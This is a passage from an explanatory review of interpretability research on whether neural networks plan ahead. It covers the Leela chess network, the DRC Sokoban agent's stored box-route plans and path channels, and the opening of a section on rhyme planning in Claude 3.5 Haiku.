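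One of their traces covers a mate in two with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4. The network encodes on g6 that the pawn on h7 defends that square, while a cluster of features for rook attacks is active on h4. Another feature in the last layer carries information about the rook's threat back to g6.

The trace agrees with the route that Jenner and colleagues found, and it helps answer the question that patching left open. The information on h4 concerns a rook attack, and the network uses it to support the knight move. But this is only one example, and it relies on people's interpretations of the features. The auxiliary networks also reproduce activations imperfectly, with errors that by one measure can approach 30% of the activations' size.

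Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's two most probable moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. The overlap averaged 7%, falling to 1.6% when one move was much more probable than the other and rising to 8.4% when their probabilities were close. They conclude that the network processes candidate moves in parallel.

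This does not show that the network represents what would follow each move. Leela computes each move's score from that move's source and target squares, so different moves should depend on largely different features even if none of those features concerns the future.

### The effect of selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues chose the 22,500 puzzles, only 2.5% of the original collection, because look-ahead was likely to help in them, so they claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. Miłosz and colleagues note that interpretability studies of these networks rely almost entirely on tactical puzzles, which may be a poor guide to ordinary play. When they fine-tuned a Leela network on puzzles alone, it became better at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in play.

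Keeping only solved puzzles with predictable replies also makes the probe's task easier. If the opponent had several good replies, the third move would depend on which one was played, and no probe could predict it reliably. The 92% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the network represents its next move in general. But selection cannot easily explain the causal effects. The network could have solved these puzzles without showing any special effect on the third move's square, and Sandmann and colleagues later found similar patterns in puzzles that the network ultimately gets wrong.

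The high number of sacrifices is a more serious problem. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves share a target square, compared with 47% in the original collection. When both moves target the same square, such as g6, activations there might concern the knight's arrival, the pawn's capture or both.

When Jenner and colleagues analysed the other 17% separately, most effects were weaker but followed the same pattern. The exception was L12H12, where zeroing the link from the third move's square to the first now had less effect than zeroing all the head's other links. Zeroing the link from the third move's square to the second, which they tested in case the head served the opponent's move instead, had even less effect. In Cruz's type 123, no single head had a strong effect. The evidence that future squares matter therefore extends beyond sacrifices, but the best-understood mechanism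 may be limited to them.

### The missing reply

The sacrifice on g6 works because Black's pawn captures the knight and leaves the h-file. A calculation of the line would have to account for this reply. Yet patching the opponent's target square had little effect, even in puzzles where that square differed from the player's squares. Cruz also found little effect for the second and fourth moves.

Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so the network may need little computation to find them. Removing the opponent's best reply also may not make the player's move look worse. If the network fails to represent a strong defence, the attack may even look better.

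The choice of altered boards may also hide the reply. Patching can reveal only information that differs between the two boards. In the knight puzzle, a piece on h6 stops the mate but does not stop the pawn from capturing the knight. If the network represents the capture the same way on both boards, swapping the activations will have no effect.

Cruz used probes to read the target squares of both sides' moves with high accuracy in puzzles where all five moves landed on different squares, although the fourth move was harder to read than the fifth. Probe results alone don't establish that the network uses this information.

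Lin and colleagues provide some causal evidence about the opponent, though for BT4. They examined a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.75%. One of its features marks certain squares that an opposing rook defends, and this feature was active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied the activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.32%. So the network's choice depends on which squares the opponent defends. But it could use that information without representing the opponent's capture as a step in a sequence.

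### Calculation or pattern matching

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network*, goes further and disputes that Jenner and colleagues have shown an algorithm or a form of reasoning. In the knight puzzle, the pattern-matching explanation is that the network would have learned to sacrifice a knight beside the king when a rook can reach the opened column. Patching h4 or cutting its link to g6 would disrupt that learned pattern too.

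The piece-movement heads and the reuse of L12H12 at different distances suggest that the network assembles its answer from parts that work in many positions, rather than using a separate pattern for every combination. But nobody has shown that it computes the moves in order. In Cruz's probing experiments, accuracy for both sides' moves generally peaked around layer 13, which gives no clear sign that the network works out the second move and then uses it to find the third.

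The depth of the layers a network relies on is not a reliable sign of calculation either. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Litman ablated each attention head in turn and averaged the heads' depths, weighting each head by how much ablating it changed a move's score. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper for forks, depending on the piece.

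However, the average also moved to later layers for quiet moves and blunders. Mates in one, two and three moves showed similar shifts after Litman subtracted the shift for the best alternative move in the same position. The network therefore uses later layers more at higher skill levels, but the extra depth doesn't correspond to a longer line of play.

A more decisive test of Leela would interfere with the intermediate step, the opponent's reply. In the knight puzzle, researchers could edit the activations to encode a pawn staying on h7. If the network calculates the line step by step, the rook-attack features on h4 should weaken, and the network should become less likely to choose the knight move.

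## The plan stored inside a Sokoban-playing agent

The Sokoban agent carries its activations over from one move to the next in a memory laid out like the board, whereas the chess network works out each move afresh from the current position. Two research teams have used this memory to predict the routes along which the agent will push its boxes, and have changed those routes by editing the activations.

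### Why Sokoban rewards foresight

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of floor and wall squares. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. The aim is to get every box onto a target square. Because the player can push boxes but not pull them, some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never move again, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved.

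Other bad moves look like progress. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box.

Most of the research uses Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid, with walls around the edge that leave an 8 × 8 playing area. There are three grades of difficulty. "Unfiltered" levels come straight from the generator, "medium" levels are those a small trained network failed ten times, and "hard" levels are those a stronger network failed ten times.

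### The DRC agent

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019) built the agent to find out whether an ordinary network could learn to plan without a model of its environment or a design that imitates a planning procedure. They called it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that stores its memory as a grid. The version most studied since, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers, each with 32 memory values for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square using the 3 × 3 patch around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board.

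The agent passes through all three layers three times before each move. These passes are called ticks. If s is the content of the memory, i_t the encoded picture of the board at move t, and f one tick, then

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

This gives nine layers of computation per move. Information spreads through the patches about one square per layer, although a shortcut also gives each layer averages and maxima over the whole board. The last part of the network turns the memory into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward, called the value.

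Training used reward alone. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. In the corridor example, the tempting push earns a point at once but forfeits the 10 for finishing. Training made moves more likely when they led to more reward than the value had predicted. It did not include example solutions or the task of predicting the next board, so the network learned whatever it did about the effects of its pushes because this raised the reward.

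### What the agent's behaviour suggested

Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning in the agent's behaviour: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and improving with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new unfiltered levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that simulates the future with a model of its environment, solved 84%. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

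The most suggestive result came when the team forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute while the board stayed the same. This raised the share of medium levels it solved by about 5%. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

Bush and colleagues later made this test more specific with handcrafted corridor levels like the example above. If the agent works its way along the corridor, longer corridors should need more thinking time. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14.

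Heuristics could still explain these results. A rule such as "do not block a square that leads to an unfinished box" might also need several ticks, because information about the far box has to cross the board. The rule would then take longer to apply in longer corridors, even if the network never formed a sequence of actions. Guez and colleagues deliberately left the mechanism out of their definition of planning. They wrote that a network trained to copy a planner almost perfectly should arguably count as planning too, however it worked inside.

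### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked inside it for two concepts that could make up a plan. Each concept gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never.

- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if no box will leave it again.

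If the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square up, the Box Push Direction is "right" for the box's current square and the next one, and "up" for the square after that. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the team could assign them only after the agent had finished the level.

They trained linear probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe read only the 32 memory values that one layer held for the square in question. A larger one read the values for the 3 × 3 patch around that square. The baseline probes had the same design but read the contents of the board instead of the memory values.

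Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. The table gives the averages of their published per-label scores.

| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Agent's memory (range over three layers) | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
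| Agent Approach Direction | 3 × 3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction | 3 × 3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a probe given only an empty floor square cannot tell where a box will go. The baseline never predicted "up", "down" or "left". The effect of probe size is more informative, because a wider view roughly doubled the baseline's score but added little to the score from the agent's memory. Probes covering 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares showed the same pattern. The network has therefore already gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns.

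When the team drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They often showed a complete solution within the agent's first few moves. Mistakes were more common in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the box routes and fills in the agent's steps where needed.

The decoded routes also improved during thinking time, with the macro F1 score for both concepts rising over five forced waiting steps (15 ticks). The agent began to benefit from thinking time early in training, as the two concepts emerged. This fits the view that the network uses the time to improve its plan, although many abilities improve together during training.

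### Writing a different route into memory

Bush and colleagues edited the decoded plan to test whether the agent follows it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the shorter route.

The team steered the agent by adding a probe's vector w for the desired label to the memory g at chosen squares:

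g′ = g + w.

They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also marked the start of the long route with the direction that led along it, until the agent had taken the first step or made the first push along that route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

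| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vector | Agent's path: random vector | Box route: probe vector | Box route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between vectors. Evidently, disturbing the memory along the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The evidence is therefore strongest where the gap is large, as in the third layer, and weaker for box routes in the first layer.

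The team had marked only the first square of the long route, but the agent followed all of it. In the examples they published, the decoded plan also changed to show the rest of that route. The network supplied the remaining steps, so the edit did more than force a single move. The edits worked less well without the "never" vectors, especially those for the agent's own path.

Bush and colleagues also used edits to improve the agent's play. In 200 corridor levels, the unaided agent always blocked the entrance and failed, but it solved most of them when given extra thinking time. The researchers edited the agent's memory to represent it later stepping onto the target at the entrance. When made in the second layer, this edit often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Changing how the agent represented a later step thus changed its current push, much as extra thinking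 time did.

### Plans 50 steps ahead

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another DRC(3,3) in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and reached a similar conclusion. They say a network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can predict its future actions from its activations and editing those activations changes the actions to match the edit.

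The researchers tested their probes on hard levels and left out the first five steps, when the plan is still forming. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and the probe for the agent's directions scored 72.3%. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The probe predicts the next push off each square, so the route for the last box can stay unchanged in memory while the agent deals with the other three. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the network calculates a chain of 50 steps. The 90% figure covers only moves that happened, while the F1 score also accounts for predicted moves that did not happen.

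For the causal test, the team edited the activations at the square of the box or the agent. With h for the activations, p for the probe's vector and α for a chosen target score, the edit was

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p).

The product h · p is the probe's score for a direction. For example, if the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises the score by 18. If the score is above 30, the edit changes nothing. The team also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

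Editing the box direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came from edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could not usefully leave, such as against a wall. The team therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without such a deadlock, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser measure.

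The represented plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. Six steps of thinking time raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, close to the gain in the original experiments, but the share declined slightly with more than 16 steps. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The added computation seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes.

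A network can represent such a plan without any memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network that computes everything anew at each move, and the probe scored 84.5%. However, that network's plans did not improve from one step to the next, and it solved fewer of the difficult levels than the DRC. The DRC's memory therefore allows the agent to keep working on its plan.

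### Pacing in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle back to its starting point without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. They proposed that training favoured this "pacing" because it gives the network more ticks to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

Most of the 13,702 cycles recorded on medium levels began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. The plan then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at matching steps outside them. The two distributions overlap, so some cycles may be accidental.

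The interventions give stronger evidence that the agent mostly needed the time its cycles took, rather than the movement. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the team replaced each cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

They also trained new agents that could wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant.

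The team calls most of the pacing deliberate, but the network may not represent a need for more time. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Training could have produced the same behaviour if an unfinished plan leaves the network without a strong preference for any push, and harmless steps lose less reward than a wrong move.

### Transfer to larger levels

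The DRC's recurrent layers can run on a board of any size because they use the same weights at every square. Only the final part, which selects the move, requires a 10 × 10 board. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with probes that read the next action at every square, then combined the probes' outputs into one move. They did not retrain the recurrent layers.

The modified agent solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. In a collection of levels made for human players, it solved 221 of the 486 that fitted the original size, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag mazes up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much computing time it had. The stored plan is thus not tied to the boards used in training, but the agent can complete routes only up to a limited length.

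### How the two teams' results compare

The two teams used the same network design, but their agents and tests differed enough that their percentages can't be compared directly.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Input | Symbolic 8 × 8 board | 10 × 10 picture, one pixel per square |
| Probe for the agent's path | Direction of arrival at a square | Direction of departure from a square |
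| Activations read by the main probes | 32 per square, from one layer | 192 per square, from all three layers |
| Levels used to test the probes | Unfiltered | Hard |
| Levels used for the edits | 400 handcrafted levels with two routes | Hard levels, with about 24,000 data points |
| A successful edit | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action follows the edit |

The two teams' results differ most for edits meant to change the agent's own path, which succeeded more than 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues but only 7.1% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues. The design of the tests probably explains much of this difference. Bush and colleagues kept marking the whole short path as "never", in levels where the agent only had to choose between paths. Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square and suggest that the activations at other squares still contradicted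 the edit.

Later work on the second agent supports this explanation and shows more clearly how the plan is stored. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the 96 channels in the agent's three layers. A channel holds one activation for each square. They found that many channels each stand for one direction of movement. For instance, high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right, so researchers can read the plan without a probe.

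The team classified 59 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own path succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. This rate was lower than for the box channels because the path channels affect the agent only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases when it was. Four other agents, trained separately, had the same kind of channels.

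### One plan or several

Both teams' probes assign each square a single direction, so they can't show two routes that cross the same square in different directions. The channels can represent both routes, because when two boxes are due to leave a square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the direction of the later push before the earlier one is made. But the agent intends to make both pushes, so they are parts of one plan rather than alternatives.

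Taufeeque and colleagues looked for rival plans in their 2024 study. In one level, the probe first showed a box going down and right, then showed a different route, which the agent took. They found no sign that the network had held both routes at once. In another level, built with two equally good paths, the agent went right for three steps, then turned back and went left. The network may have represented both paths throughout, or it may have dropped one and then formed the other.

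They also searched for scores that the network might use to compare plans. A probe on the whole memory could read the agent's value estimate almost perfectly, but the team thinks the probe was probably counting the squares that the agent would step on. Probes on single squares did not reveal separate values for different routes. The team concluded that the agent does not search by generating several plans and choosing the best. They had low confidence in this conclusion because the network might compare plans in a way their probes could not detect.

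## How the Sokoban agent builds, revises and abandons routes

Two 2025 studies followed the Sokoban agent's plan tick by tick as it formed. They found that routes grow, run into obstacles and disappear. In some levels, two routes for the same box are present at the same time.

### Five patterns in the forming plan

Bush and colleagues tracked the arrows their box probe decoded over the first few moves of a level. They describe five recurring patterns and give five examples of each.

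Three of the patterns concern how routes grow. In forward extension, a chain of arrows starts at a box and lengthens until it reaches a target. In backward extension, the chain starts at a target and grows back towards a box. In one level, for example, a chain grew from the lower-right target to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. A chain from a box often meets one from a target halfway. In parallel extension, several chains grow during the same tick.

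Bush and colleagues compare the whole process to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. It is parallel because the agent's layers apply the same arithmetic to every square at once, whereas standard search programs extend one position at a time. Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well because the boxes and targets provide obvious starting points at both ends.

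The other two patterns concern revision. In adaptation, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then lead one of them to a different target. In one level, the lower-left and upper-left boxes both had routes to the leftmost target for the first three ticks. The upper-left box could reach only that target. Over the next two ticks, the lower-left box's route switched to a target at the top right.

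In the last pattern, the agent replaces a shorter route that cannot work with a longer one. In one level, the arrows first led a box down into a corridor, the shortest way to its target. But the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have got beside it to push it further or reached another box beyond it. Within the first six ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor.

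### Selected examples and measured results

The evidence for all five patterns comes from selected examples. Bush and colleagues built the levels by hand so that the plans would be easy to see, and they call this part of their evidence qualitative. They don't report how often each pattern occurs in ordinary levels. The arrows show only that one route disappeared and another replaced it, although Bush and colleagues write that the agent "realizes" a route is infeasible.

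The team also changed the level while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the plan changed in only three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Another possible explanation is that the network repairs broken routes but does not reliably compare a working route with a better one.

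As described earlier, measurements show that the decoded plan becomes more accurate over 15 extra ticks and that longer corridors require more thinking time. Examples from the longest corridors suggest why. The agent's decoded path grew backwards from the box at the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed from pushing the near box onto its target to pushing that box out of the way. The measurements are consistent with the agent extending its plan backwards, but other ways of improving a plan could also raise the accuracy.

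### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how well a probe could decode the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when given five steps of thinking time. The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent benefited reliably from thinking time only once its plan was fairly easy to decode. This benefit emerged at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to improve its plan during thinking time.

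Taufeeque and colleagues tracked when one part of the planning mechanism formed in their own agent. The connections through which different push directions suppress one another stayed close to zero for the first 10 million training steps. They had taken their final form by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the agent's two billion, though they continued to strengthen afterwards. The two agents were trained differently, so their timings need not match, but signs of planning appeared early in both.

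### How routes spread and stop

The patterns describe what the plan looks like as it changes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that produce those changes. They studied the channels that each represent one direction of movement, which they call path channels.

The network updates these channels with kernels, small blocks of weights that determine how each square's new value depends on the previous values around it. One group of kernels processes the picture of the board and activates a few squares around boxes and targets, where the routes start. A second group, the plan-extension kernels, extends the routes. A forward kernel for "box right" raises the value of the square to the right of an active one. A backward kernel raises the value of the square to the left, from which a push would move the box to the active square.

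Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights than the kernels for straight lines, so a route mostly turns when it can't continue straight. Together, the extension kernels encode where a box ends up after each kind of push, which is part of a model of the environment that the agent's designers did not supply.

Walls and targets produce negative values in the path channels, which cancel activation that would otherwise spread into the wall or past the target. The extension kernels can carry negative values along a route as well as positive ones. A dead end can therefore weaken the activation of the squares that lead to it, one after another, back to the point where another route branches off.

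The team used this account to help the agent with large zigzag mazes and larger versions of another handmade level, where activation faded as the route grew. Without retraining the agent, they multiplied the weights that maintain and update its memory by 1.2. The agent then solved zigzag mazes of up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before. Larger factors could leave the plan stuck in a loop, with activations changing chaotically.

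### A small grid worked by hand

A toy example with invented numbers shows how these parts work together. A box on square A has to reach the target on square G, and walls surround the grid. The example ignores where the player has to stand.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | wall | E |
| F | wall | G (target) |

The open route runs through B, C and E. The blocked route runs through D and ends at F. Four rules update the plan:

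1. On the first tick, A gets a 3 for "down" and a 2 for "right", and E gets a 2 for "down" because it is next to the target.
2. On each later tick, every unfinished route grows by one square and keeps its value. Routes from the box grow forwards, and routes from the target grow backwards.
3. A box on F can go no further, so F gets −8 when a route reaches it. On each later tick, the negative value adds itself to the square before.
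4. The larger value on A decides the first push.

| Tick | Blocked route | Open route | First push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A down: 3 | A right: 2, E down: 2 | Down |
| 2 | D down: 3 | B right: 2, C down: 2 | Down |
| 3 | F: −8 | No change | Down |
| 4 | D down: 3 − 8 = −5 | No change | Down |
| 5 | A down: 3 − 5 = −2 | No change | Right |

The two halves of the open route meet on the second tick, but the agent still favours "down" until the negative value from F has travelled back to A. An agent that moves after three ticks would push the box down, which is the wrong way. With one extra step of thinking time, which adds three ticks, it would push the box right.

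The choice at A depends on an obstacle two pushes away. If the wall between F and G were open floor, F would not get the −8, and the agent would push the box down. But no number in the example gives the length or value of a whole route. Unlike the example, the real network has many overlapping channels for each direction, and it also tends to strengthen routes that connect a box to a target.

### Testing the negative values

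Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same process in a handmade 20 × 20 level. A route growing back from the target reached a junction, took the straighter branch and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall and weakened that branch. The other branch became active and joined the route growing from the box. When the team changed the negative values around the wall to positive ones, the dead-end branch survived and the plan ran through the wall.

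They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels, choosing moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had held a negative value. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which represent pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead.

The figure was 48.9% for short-term channels. The team attributes the difference to other uses of negative values in those channels, such as settling conflicts between directions and avoiding moves that make the level unsolvable. Both percentages concern single squares. They show that negative neighbours often cause planned squares to lose activation, but not how often the intervention changed the agent's route.

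### When both routes are open

The network uses a winner-takes-all mechanism to choose between two routes that both work, because negative values from walls can't settle that choice. In the short-term channels, each push direction strengthens itself and suppresses the other directions on the same square, so a small advantage soon becomes large. The mechanism doesn't operate in the long-term channels, which allows the network to keep plans for later pushes.

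The team demonstrated this in a level where a box could go right and then down, or down and then right, over the same distance. While the agent was computing its first move, both routes were visible in the channels, with similar values on the box's square. Over the next two moves, "down" became dominant and the other route disappeared, because the weights through which "down" reinforces itself are slightly larger than those for "right". When the team set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

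This is direct evidence that the network can represent two available routes for one box at the same time, which the 2024 probes had not shown. However, the evidence comes from a level built to produce a tie, and the study gives no figure for how often two complete routes coexist in ordinary levels.

Another handmade level, with one route of 13 squares to the target and one of 7, tested whether the network selects the shorter of two routes. The team wrote all but two squares of each route into the agent's memory. The network completed both and selected the longer one because it had higher activation when it connected. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network selected the shorter one. The team concludes that the network selects whichever route connects first, and that length has no separate effect. In normal play this is usually the shorter route,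 because it takes fewer ticks to complete.

### Evidence from other agents and AI researchers

The four other agents that Taufeeque and colleagues examined also had forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. This is the best evidence that the mechanism was not an accident of one training run. The team did not examine other designs and warns that a transformer, for example, might learn something different. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design, but they did not analyze its weights in this way.

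*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) tested whether AI systems could rediscover the findings of Bush and colleagues. Six AI agents based on commercial language models worked in Station, an environment where they choose their own experiments and share results. They received the research question, the puzzle and a trained Sokoban network, but not the findings or web access. Du and Chung had divided the original findings into 11 claims beforehand, and a language model judged whether the final reports stated each claim and gave evidence for it.

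| Type of finding | Number of claims | Average share recovered over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan with probes | 4 | 99.1% |
| How the plan forms | 4 | 63.9% |
| Changing the plan by intervention | 3 | 60.5% |
| All | 11 | 75.8% |

The four claims about plan formation were that the Sokoban agent refines its plans gradually, revises bad routes, extends routes in parallel, and extends them from both boxes and targets. The AI agents failed to recover the last claim. If the judge never gave them credit for it, they must have recovered the other three about 85% of the time on average.

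The experiment gives some extra support for refinement, revision and parallel extension, but it is not an independent replication. The AI agents analysed a network the researchers supplied, the scoring rewarded agreement with the original paper, and Chung is an author of both papers. Du and Chung can't rule out that the language models had seen the original findings in training. They point out that other AI research systems, given the same question and materials, recovered only 6% to 19% of the claims, so memory alone probably does not explain the result. The experiment adds no support for bidirectional search, but the AI agents' failure to find it is not strong evidence against it, because they may not have run a suitable test.

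### Is the abandoned route a rejected alternative?

A route counts as a rejected alternative only if it was available and lost on a comparison of consequences. There is a good case that the agent rejects routes in this sense. Its memory contains the abandoned route before the box moves, and the route disappears because of an obstacle further along it. The intervention at the wall shows that the obstacle's negative values cause this. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is in a given situation, because targets strengthen the pushes that lead to them and obstacles weaken the pushes that would run into them. They list "representation of rejected alternative plans" among the features of the channels that a simple statistical model would miss. They even present the agent as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues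 a goal through its own internal reasoning.

The opposing case is that the network only spreads and cancels activation. A square's value changes mainly in response to nearby squares and to competing directions on the same square. Nobody has found an activation that represents how good a whole route is. A dead end would lose its activation even if the box had nowhere else to go, so the loss does not require the network to compare routes. The team also reports that small changes, such as moving the agent one square, sometimes change the chosen plan for no apparent benefit.

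The agent's process could still compare routes even though it is local. For example, a standard way to find the shortest path through a maze is to spread out from the start one square at a time in every direction. The first path to reach the exit is the shortest, although no step compares the lengths of two complete paths. Whether the Sokoban agent makes a comparison in this sense depends on whether the consequences of both routes affect which one it chooses.

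Each published case meets only part of this requirement. The agent rejects a blocked route because of where it leads, but the obstacle alone rules it out, whatever the other route is like. The box could never have completed the blocked route, so it was hardly an available option. In the level with two equal routes, both are available and compete directly, but they lead to the same result, and a quirk of the weights decides between them.

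The test with routes of 13 and 7 squares comes closer, because changing how much of the longer route remained changed which route won. But the researchers had put both routes into the network's memory themselves, and the longer one won when both had the same distance left. The network was therefore comparing the progress and strength of the two routes rather than their total length.

Some of the adaptation examples look more like choices based on wider consequences. In the level where the network first planned routes for two boxes to the same target, it rerouted the box that could go to another target. Neither team has traced how the network resolves such a conflict, and local competition around the target might produce the same result.

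The data therefore support the claim that the agent represents routes it does not take, sometimes at the same time as the one it takes. They also show that it drops some routes because of obstacles several pushes away, but not that it compares two workable routes by their consequences. To test for such a comparison, researchers could give one box two open routes, each of which could create a problem for another box later. They could then edit the network's representation of one problem at a time, as with the corridor lengths in the maze example.

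## Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a couplet has to end in a rhyme, so researchers can check whether a language model represents possible rhyming words before it begins the line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that features for two possible rhymes were active before the model wrote the first word of the line.

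### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen later drew on that study to define latent planning. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It is planning if it has a representation of some word or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write t at a later position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words before t that prepare for it.

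In their example, a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets only the first condition. The model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" before the name of any capital, so it doesn't need "Austin" to choose that word. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model needs some idea of "accountant" to choose "an" over "a".

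The second condition is harder to meet because each kind of goal needs its own preparation. To prepare for "accountant", the model has to pick the right article, but to prepare for a rhyme, it may have to write a whole phrase. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to prepare only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their prediction error. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a".

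It is also harder to test. Even if changing the representation of the future word also changes the words before it, the new words may not suit the new ending any better than the old ones did.

Neither condition requires the model to represent more than one option. A model that represented only "rabbit" and wrote towards it would meet both.

### The replacement model and its graphs

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a computation is hard to follow from neuron to neuron. Anthropic's researchers therefore built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computation with parts that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method.

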